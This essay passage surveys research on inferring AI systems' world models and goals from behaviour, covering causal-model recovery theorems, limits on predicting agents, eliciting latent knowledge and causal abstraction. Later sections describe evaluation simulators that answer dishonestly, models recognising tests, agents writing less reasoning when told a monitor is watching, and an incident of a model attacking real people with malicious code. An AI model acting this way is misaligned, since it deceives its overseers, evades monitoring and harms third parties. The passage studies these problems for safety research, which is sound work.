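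E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

where π*_σ is the best policy after the change. The number δ is a bound on the agent's regret, the expected utility that it loses by not acting optimally.

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. If δ is small, they determine an approximation. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some of the weaker arrows. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret.

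The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The examiner knows the utility function and which variables exist, but not how they affect one another.
- The variables include every common cause.
- The decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment. Diagnosing a disease usually fits this description, but driving a car doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every possible state of the environment, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn.

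There are exceptions even then, but they require finely tuned probabilities. For example, a variable might change how widely the utility varies without changing its average, so it would never affect the best decision.

### A two-action example

Suppose an agent must label patients "healthy" or "ill" without examining them, and scores 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. With a certain drug, 70% of patients are healthy, compared with 10% without it. The probabilities come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), but the medical story is invented. The person examining the agent knows the scoring rule but doesn't know either percentage.

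The examiner first tells the agent that every patient gets the drug, and the agent answers "healthy". The examiner then describes a change that makes every patient ill, and the agent answers "ill". Finally, the examiner mixes the two cases. Each patient gets the drug with probability q, and otherwise goes without it and is certain to become ill.

| Probability of getting the drug (q) | Expected score for "healthy" | Expected score for "ill" |
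|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An optimal agent switches its answer at q = 5/7. If h is the unknown share of treated patients who are healthy, "healthy" is correct with probability qh and "ill" with probability 1 − qh. The agent switches when these are equal, so h = 1/(2q) = 0.7. The examiner can repeat the test for untreated patients, but mix in a change that makes patients healthy for certain. The agent then switches at q = 5/9, so 90% of untreated patients are ill. Since the examiner set the treatment by intervention and the illness rates differ, the drug must influence the illness.

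If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, so the examiner could only conclude that h is between 0.64 and 0.78. Halving the regret roughly halves this range. In a larger graph, the examiner starts with the variables that affect the utility directly, then works back through their causes. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and showed that it can recover the causal model from the choices of imperfect agents.

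The theorem also implies that an agent can't learn to cope with these changes from data that don't determine the causal structure. Richens and Everitt imagine a medical assistant trained on the records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes painkillers every day because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. If the assistant has learned only that painkillers and illness go together, it might diagnose an illness the user doesn't have.

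### Agents that change their environment

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover agents that earn reward by changing their surroundings, such as robots and coding agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar result for these agents in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also give conditions under which an examiner can use one robust agent to recover the full causal model, and then work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

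The algorithm in the shorter paper, the source of the drug example, requires that the agent be optimal and that the examiner already know the agent's utility function and which variables its decision affects directly. It recovers the causes and probabilities of every other variable, but not the probabilities of the variables that the decision affects directly. This limits its use for predicting plans, because every plan begins with the direct effects of an action.

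### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* considers new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe and reach all of them. A world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities P_ss′(a), the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, and call the number of simple goals in a sequence its depth. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

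To estimate one transition probability, the examiner follows these steps:

1. Give the agent the goal of returning to state s and taking action a there a fixed number of times.
2. Let it choose between two ways to succeed: either s′ follows at most r times, or s′ follows more than r times.
3. Raise r from zero and note when the agent switches from the second option to the first.

An optimal agent switches when r reaches the median number of times that s′ follows. If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent makes 10 attempts, it switches at r = 3, so the examiner can infer that the probability is roughly between 0.27 and 0.36. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 0.30 to 0.31.

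For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. When P is 0.3, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth (n) | Largest error at a failure rate of 10% | Largest error at a failure rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.020 |

An agent must have learned an accurate model of its world if its chance of achieving very long goals is at least a tenth of the best possible chance, even if it usually fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes needn't have learned anything about the transition probabilities.

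The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% allow an error of almost 0.005, about five times the true probability. An agent could meet the standard without knowing that an action occasionally causes an accident, which may be what a safety examiner wants to find out.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents trained with varying amounts of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the algorithm to work, at least in small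 environments.

### New environments require more causal knowledge than new goals

A model that is good enough for any goal in one environment may be inadequate when the environment changes. Suppose a heating system's state consists of the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading. If an agent's model gives the probability of each combination after each action, the agent can plan for any goal about the two, such as warming the room and then letting it cool. It doesn't need to know whether the temperature determines the reading or the other way round, because the same probabilities are compatible with both.

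If someone then tampers with the thermometer so that it reads five degrees too high, an agent that has the direction of causation backwards would expect the room to become warmer. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Neither kind of competence guarantees knowledge of counterfactuals. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. Richens and Everitt suggest that the causal models of capable agents could support formal definitions of harm and intent. But some of these definitions rely on counterfactuals, so an examiner would need more than the recovered probabilities to apply them.

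### Random choices, average performance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises, can see the whole state and performs well on every goal. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Aran Nayebi, November 2026) explains how to drop these assumptions by treating predictions as bets. The agent bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions, and it only has to perform well on average.

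If an outcome has a probability of 0.9, betting against it wins a ninth as often as betting on it. An agent that averages 5% below the best possible score on such bets can therefore choose the wrong side at most 6% of the time. If the probability is 0.55, the same average shortfall allows it to choose the wrong side up to 28% of the time. We can therefore infer from an agent's competence that it can distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but we can infer little about its predictions when the odds are nearly even.

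The same argument shows that some agents need memory. After a predator disappears behind a rock, an animal may see the same landscape as if no predator had come, but it should make a different bet about whether it is safe to look for food. An animal that has forgotten the predator must bet wrongly in one of the two situations. Nayebi proves that low average regret limits how often an agent's memory can merge situations that call for opposite, confident predictions.

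Simple bets show only whether the agent should consider an outcome more likely than not. To recover the probability, the examiner lets the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15, so the estimate is rough even for a very good agent.

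These probabilities concern what the agent will observe. They don't generally determine the hidden rules of the environment, because different rules can produce the same observations. A competent agent also doesn't have to distinguish between situations that its tasks never test. A thermostat can control the heating well by reacting to the current temperature, without predicting anything.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that if the goals refer to hidden states instead, the 2025 theorem applies even to an agent to which every state looks the same. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice, and may achieve a goal without knowing it. All its knowledge of the environment is in that first choice. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned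 only what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

### Does encoding a model amount to containing one?

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the term "world model" in the 2024 paper's title is misleading. The term implies that an agent consults an internal representation of the world, but the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

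A policy can carry information about the world without containing anything we would usually call a model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who knows nothing about an environment and then learns that a certain policy is optimal there. Since each policy is optimal in only some environments, the observer has learned something about this environment, whatever the agent is like inside.

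A table listing the correct first move for each of the examiner's goals would also give the examiner accurate probabilities, although the table doesn't predict anything. Such a table would become impractical if the agent had to handle a wide range of goals, so the objection is weaker for general agents. However, the 2025 proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and doing well on those doesn't show that the agent uses the same model elsewhere.

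Richens and colleagues set out to recover a causal model of the true environment, but someone who wants to know whether an agent expected its action to cause harm needs the agent's own model, including its mistakes. They show that their algorithm also recovers this model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. This result assumes that the agent has a model and does not prove that it has one. If an agent plans poorly, the algorithm can also miss things the agent knows, which is one reason to examine a network's activations as well as its choices.

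### Near-optimality in real systems

The 2024 theorem requires low regret after every mixture of local interventions on every variable, which no finite set of tests could confirm. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. Real systems may fall well short of the theorem's standard. In the block-stacking experiments described earlier, language models often failed to use abilities they had.

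The Alignment Forum post adds that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem receives a description of each one. Richens and Everitt answer that being told about a change can only make the task easier, so an agent needs at least the same knowledge when it isn't told. This is a good defense of the claim that the agent needs a causal model, but it doesn't show that an examiner could recover that model, because the examiner's descriptions are useful only if the agent understands and believes them.

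*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that requiring good performance on every goal is unrealistic. If a suboptimal agent chooses its actions without randomising, using only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it does worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that completes purchases on a website may need to know exactly what happens when it logs in, but not what most of the other links do.

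This approach also gives tighter bounds for shorter goals. With a depth of 10, a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of 0.3, the largest possible error is 0.08, compared with 0.23 under the 2025 theorem. But the certification procedure needs the true probability as an input, so an examiner can use it to check what an agent knows about a familiar environment, but not to learn about a new one.

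### The examiner has to know the goal

The main limitation for alignment is that the 2024 theorem assumes the agent's utility function is known. In the drug example, the examiner calculated that 70% of treated patients were healthy by assuming that the agent valued correct "healthy" and "ill" answers equally. If it valued a correct "ill" 1.5 times as much as a correct "healthy", the same switch at q = 5/7 would imply that 84% were healthy.

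The examiner could detect this mistake by mixing untreated patients who are certain to be healthy with untreated patients who are certain to be ill. An agent that cared equally about both answers would switch when half the patients were healthy, but this one would switch at 60%. Now suppose the agent also wanted to make the drug look effective, so it gained an extra 0.2 whenever it called a treated patient healthy. It would pass the check, because the check includes only untreated patients. In the main experiment it would switch at q = 0.625, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that the drug left 80% of patients healthy.

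The 2025 theorem has a similar limit, because it assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the examiner gives it. Richens and colleagues' algorithm derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so an examiner who doesn't yet know what the system is pursuing lacks one of the algorithm's two inputs. They compare it with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model.

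## Can a system's goal be established from its behaviour alone?

Someone who has only a record of what a system did knows neither its goal nor its world model. Two recent proofs show that uncertainty remains even when one of the two is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who knows the utility an AI maximises still cannot always predict what it will do in new conditions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show that accurate feedback does not guarantee that an AI system will learn the intended goal, even if it understands its environment correctly.

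### Two world models that fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues treat an AI as choosing the decision with the highest expected utility in its own world model, a structural causal model that the observer can't see. The observer does see the situations the AI meets, its decisions and the utility that results. An AI is *grounded* in an environment if its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision it could make there. In symbols, with P̂ for probabilities in the AI's model and P for the real ones,

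P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)) for every decision d

where v stands for the values of all the variables. Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce a grounded AI, because the system learns from the results of its own actions. But grounding doesn't extend to changes that come from outside, so a grounded AI can still be wrong about what would happen if someone else altered the environment.

An AI is *weakly predictable* in new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be suboptimal in every world model compatible with the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

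Bellot and colleagues show with a medical example how prediction can fail. An AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease, and its utility is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise. Each patient's blood pressure has the value 0 or 1. Patients also come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The AI might have either of two world models, here called A and B:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works at usual blood pressure (both models) | What works with blood pressure fixed at 1, in model A | What works with blood pressure fixed at 1, in model B |
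|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

At their usual blood pressure, 60% of patients get well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. The two models give the same values for these and every other probability that the observer could estimate, so the AI prefers treatment 1 whichever model it has.

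Now suppose the patients start taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. In model A, treatment 1 then works with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. In model B, treatment 1 works with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with probability 0.8. An AI with model A would keep giving treatment 1, and an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0. If model A is correct, switching would cut the recovery rate from 80% to 20%, even though the AI had chosen optimally until then and was trying to cure people throughout.

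The result is surprising because the data seem to favour treatment 1 even more strongly for patients whose blood pressure was already 1. It worked for all of them, while treatment 0 worked for only half. But the second drug gives patients of types 2, 3 and 5 a blood pressure of 1, and nobody has seen how either treatment works on them at that blood pressure. As with age in the clinic example, an unseen difference between patients affects both the variable that changes and the outcome.

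### How far behaviour narrows the possibilities

The observer can still learn something. The 40% of patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 are unaffected by the second drug. About the other 60%, the AI could believe anything. We can therefore calculate the range of success rates that the AI might expect once the drug is in use:

1. Treatment 1 works for all of the 40%, so its expected success rate is between 0.4 and 1.
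2. Treatment 0 works for half of the 40%, so its expected success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.
4. The advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. They are higher than −1, their value without any data. Model B shows that the AI could have the belief that produces the −0.4.

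The same reasoning gives a general test. For a utility of 0 or 1, and an AI that observes nothing about the patient before choosing, the observer can rule out decision d* in favour of d after the intervention do(Z=z) if

P_d(Z=z, Y=1) − [P_{d*}(Z=z, Y=1) + P_{d*}(Z≠z)] > 0

Here Y=1 means success, and the subscripts show which decision the AI makes. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact. If it fails for every pair of decisions, there are always two world models that fit the data and disagree about which decision is better.

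The last term is the share of cases in which the new condition didn't already hold, so prediction is easier when the new conditions were common in training. If treatment 1 still worked for every patient with a blood pressure of 1 and treatment 0 worked for half of them, the observer could rule out treatment 0 when more than two thirds of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1.

### Imperfect beliefs, proxy goals and extra environments

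Grounding is a demanding assumption, and so is the assumption that the observer can see the AI's true utility. Bellot and colleagues relax each of them in turn:

| What the observer may assume | Minimum advantage of treatment 1 | Minimum advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its utility is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
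| The AI pursues a proxy that holds for at least 90% of recovered patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI pursues a proxy with no known relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The figures for imperfect beliefs are estimates from a sample of distributions close to the true one, so they slightly understate the effect. Shifting a tenth of the probability to the least favourable outcomes gives −0.6 and −0.9.

The proxy goal matters more for alignment. Suppose the AI has formed its own concept of recovery and pursues that instead of the medical marker its developers measure. The observer knows only that, in training, the AI's concept also indicates recovery in at least 90% of the cases where the marker does. This doesn't restrict what the AI counts as recovery when the marker indicates illness, so even raising the 90% to 100% would improve the minimums only to −0.6 and −0.8. An observer who knows nothing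 about how the proxy relates to the marker can't predict anything about the new conditions.

An AI may also be unable to distinguish options with nearly equal utility. The observer then needs a guaranteed advantage larger than the smallest difference the AI notices. All these bounds assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops. With a small sample, the observer would know even less.

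Data from additional environments can tighten the bounds. In an invented example, the new conditions fix both blood pressure and cholesterol at 1, and only 20% of the original patients had both values. If treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, the minimum advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.1 + 0.8) = −0.7. If the AI has also worked at a hospital where a drug fixes everyone's cholesterol at 1 and 70% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, the same success rates among that 70% raise the minimum to 0.7 − (0.35 + 0.3) = 0.05. The observer can then rule out treatment 0, even though nobody has seen the AI in the new conditions.

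The observer also needs to know what the change is. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision. Some information about the new population helps. In their example, the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with that blood pressure, treatment 1's advantage is at least −0.55, while treatment 0's could be as low as −1.

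### What an AI believes about fairness and harm

Grounding is enough to establish what an AI believes about the average effects of its decisions, but not what it believes would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Bellot and colleagues apply this to fairness. They say an AI intends to be fair if, in its world model, changing people's group (for example, their race or gender) would not change the expected result of any decision about them.

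Suppose 70% of the borrowers from one group repay their loans. The AI might believe that everyone in that group would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group, or that no one would have. Either belief is compatible with its behaviour, so the believed repayment rate minus the actual rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always contains zero, so an observer can never prove from behaviour that the AI intends to be unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, so behaviour can never show that the AI is even close to fair by this standard.

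Behaviour reveals more about harm. A treatment harms a patient, in the sense that Bellot and colleagues use, if the patient would have been better off with the alternative. In the medical example, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40%. Those could be the same people or entirely different ones. Going by these overall rates alone, the observer can infer that the AI puts the probability of harm from choosing treatment 1 between 0 and 0.4. (Both of the models above put it at 0.2, because only patients of type 3 recover on treatment 0 but not on treatment 1.)

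The observer could instead ask the AI what it believes. Bellot and colleagues leave this option out, because it isn't obvious that a system's statements about its future behaviour match what it will do. Using those statements as evidence would require a system that answers honestly.

### Honest answers and true answers

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. The problem is how to train a capable AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent if the developers don't observe it. In their example, a drone streams its laser scans to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but can't interpret them, so the shapes of nearby objects are latent for the operator, while the drone may know them well. Developers can't reward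 answers about a latent variable for matching its true value, because they don't know that value.

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to separate two properties that people often confuse. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. An answer y is *honest* if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed:

P_A(Y=y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y=ŷ | observations) for every value ŷ

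P_A is the probability in the agent's model. A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes make a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee may wrongly suspect the linesmen of taking bribes and honestly overrule them when they are right. The first mistake comes from limited information and the second from a bad model of the world.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that such agents have accurate causal models. Even a less capable agent should give its best guess if it wants to score well on a test of truth. Developers might therefore hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers wherever they can check them.

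### Why correct feedback can leave the goal open

That hope depends on how the agent behaves where the developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues say a training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between a training objective U and another utility function Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every condition that training includes. The coin game is ambiguous in this way as long as the coin lies at the far end of the level.

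They can then define goal misgeneralisation formally. An agent trained on U goal misgeneralises in new conditions if:

1. its policy was optimal for U in every training condition;
2. in the new conditions, its policy is optimal for some other utility function Ũ but does very badly on U.

The second requirement distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence. If an agent bumped into walls after someone moved the coin, it would not be misgeneralising in this sense, because it wouldn't be pursuing anything well.

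Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about when goal misgeneralisation can happen. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U in the training conditions. If those conditions are ambiguous between U and Ũ, and pursuing Ũ leads to very bad results on U in some other conditions, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises.

Their example of an AI that checks computer code shows why. A human engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and the training set contains only programs that the engineer can judge without error. Let U reward the AI for giving the right label, and let Ũ reward it for giving the label that the engineer would give. The argument has four steps:

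1. Imagine an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly in all conditions, by predicting what the engineer would say.
2. The engineer is always right about the training programs, so this agent labels all of them correctly. Its policy is therefore optimal for U as well.
3. A method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce this one.
4. After training, the agent meets a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent may recognise the fault, but it labels the program correct, because the engineer would.

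The proof also applies to questions other than honesty, and to cases where no one is training the system. An auditor who tests a finished system only in conditions where U and Ũ favour the same policies is in the same position as the developers, however many tests the auditor runs.

The lemma also shows that an AI's behaviour can be unpredictable even when it has no false beliefs, a possibility that Bellot and colleagues' bounds leave open. In the medical example, a cautious observer could attribute all the uncertainty to the AI's unknown beliefs about the second drug. The code-checking agent, however, may have no false beliefs. It knows how the program works and what the engineer would say, but its behaviour is still unpredictable because its goal is uncertain.

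### Agents that learn to predict the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram as a node with an arrow to the agent's utility. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They define an *evaluation simulator* as an agent that always answers as the evaluator would, and prove two theorems about such agents.

The first concerns evaluators who make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, so that in some training condition its best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Every agent that performs optimally in training is then an evaluation simulator and gives dishonest answers. For example, suppose the agent is 95% sure that a program is faulty, but has learned that the engineer approves 90% of programs with this kind of fault. It can expect to score about 0.9 by answering "correct"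 and only about 0.1 by answering "faulty".

If the engineer instead mislabelled one program in ten at random (the numbers here are invented), the agent would score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 by answering "faulty", so honesty would still be its best policy. Many random labelling errors may therefore do less to discourage honesty than a few consistent ones.

The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under a condition not included in training. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator rather than an honest agent. This follows from the lemma, with truth as U and the evaluator's verdict as Ũ.

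Economists can get self-interested people to reveal what they know by making honesty serve their interests. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object each time. But Friedl and colleagues point out that a deployed language model gets no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to come from the goal that training gave it.

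### What the impossibility theorem does not rule out

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The proof shows that one kind of training can't guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't give the probability that the training will fail. Developers might get around this limitation in three ways.

The theorem doesn't apply if developers can show that their training method favours honest agents over evaluation simulators. It assumes the method is indifferent between the two, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, but it isn't obvious which of the two current methods favour. An honest agent needs no model of the engineer, so a preference for simple solutions might favour honesty. But a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text to predict what people would say, so it may already have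 much of what an evaluation simulator needs. Filtering out less capable agents wouldn't remove evaluation simulators, because they are as capable as honest agents.

The theorem covers feedback that depends only on behaviour. Two agents that give identical answers in training may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with interpretability methods, which study what happens inside a network. How well these methods can identify a goal is a separate empirical question.

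Developers can widen the conditions to include cases that would fool the evaluator, provided they know the answers in some other way. For example, they could plant subtle faults in working programs and label those programs faulty without asking the engineer. An agent that predicted the engineer's opinion would then lose points. It could still learn to predict the new labels, which would be wrong about faults that nobody planted or noticed, so this reduces the ambiguity but may not remove it. Adding hard cases can also make the problem worse if developers get some of the labels wrong in a predictable way. Training might have produced an evaluation simulator before, but now no other agent would score higher than one.

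I think the last option is the most useful in practice, because developers can use it without solving any open problem. It works the same way as moving the coin did.

The theorems rest on assumptions that mostly make honesty easier to achieve. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions the same way. If a question referred to something with no counterpart in the agent's model, it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer. Other assumptions narrow the results. The theorem about predictable mistakes, for instance, applies only where the agent's answer affects its score but doesn't otherwise change the environment.

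### When the agent can recognise a test

Testing an agent under a wider range of conditions helps establish its goal only if the agent can't tell the tests from real use. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

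Whether a situation is a test affects features that the agent can observe, such as implausible names or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Those features may affect its decision, so the causal graph contains the path test → cues → decision. Tests then show only what the agent does when the cues are present, which leaves its behaviour without them untested. No test would distinguish "do what the developers intend" from "do what the developers intend when this looks like a test".

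Bellot and colleagues' bounds lead to the same conclusion. If almost no tests look like real use, the share of cases without the new condition is close to 1. The minimum advantage of any one decision over another is then close to −1, so the observer can rule out almost nothing about real use.

However, an agent can notice the cues without responding to them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. In the graph, awareness concerns what the agent infers from the cues, and invariance means that this inference does not affect the decision. The 96% figure measures only awareness.

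Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring the effect. Its investigators used interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly test awareness was connected to what the model did. The judge found that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A model might remark that the scenario is artificial, or it might refrain from sabotage it would otherwise have attempted. Both could count towards the 43%, but they have very different implications for safety.

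An experimenter can measure the effect by changing the cues and keeping the task the same. OpenAI has tried something similar for monitoring. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, AI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. Because OpenAI varied what the agents were told, the result is evidence of a causal effect and not just a correlation. However, it concerns how much the agents wrote, not whether they pursued a different goal.

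An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret behaviour without such an experiment. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by getting malicious code into software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. If it believed this, the attack might be weak evidence of how it would treat people it considered real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the targets can't easily explain all of the attacks.

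Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when a model suspects it is being tested, because a well-aligned model and one whose goal is only to pass would both behave well. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

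Changing the cues could help settle that disagreement, but the experimenters would have to know which cues the models use. A model may rely on a feature of the test environment that nobody has noticed, and its written reasoning may not mention it. AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, so a model's failure to mention testing is weak evidence that it thought the situation was real.

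## Can interventions inside a neural network reveal its goal?

Two networks can give the same answers in every test and still compute them differently, so examining the computation might distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and change every part of a neural network exactly, which gives them an advantage over scientists who study brains, economies or the weather.

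Nobody can read a goal from the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Researchers therefore use causal abstraction to test whether a much simpler causal model matches the network's computation.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. Someone proposes that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The example is invented, but the test follows Geiger and colleagues' definitions:

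1. Write the proposal as a causal model with the inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S, and an output.
2. Choose the activations that supposedly hold S.
3. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, such as (4, 5, 9).
4. Run the base input again, but overwrite the chosen activations with their values from the source input.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the network should output 12.

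Without the swap, any network that adds correctly outputs 6 for the base input. With the swap, the output depends on what the chosen activations hold:

| What the overwritten activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y, as proposed | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the causal model:

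accuracy = (swaps where the two outputs match) / (all swaps tested)

If the outputs match in 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen swaps, the accuracy is 0.9. When the base and source inputs have the same x + y, the causal model predicts no change, so the outputs would match even if the swap overwrote activations that the network ignores. This happens about 7% of the time if x and y are random digits from 0 to 9. For a variable with two equally common values, the two inputs share a value in half of all swaps, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no evidence that the swapped activations encode it.

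Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several quantities. Researchers therefore use a reversible mapping to convert the activations into new coordinates, swap one of those coordinates, and convert the result back. A method called distributed alignment search, where "alignment" means the match between network and causal model, finds the mapping by training. It usually adjusts a rotation of the activations until the network's outputs match the causal model's as often as possible. Because the mapping is trained to pass this test, a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for activations chosen in advance.

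A claim about a network's computation also has to specify which part of the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper, notes that agreement between a network and a simpler model under corresponding interventions does not necessarily identify those parts.

### What a claim about a goal would need

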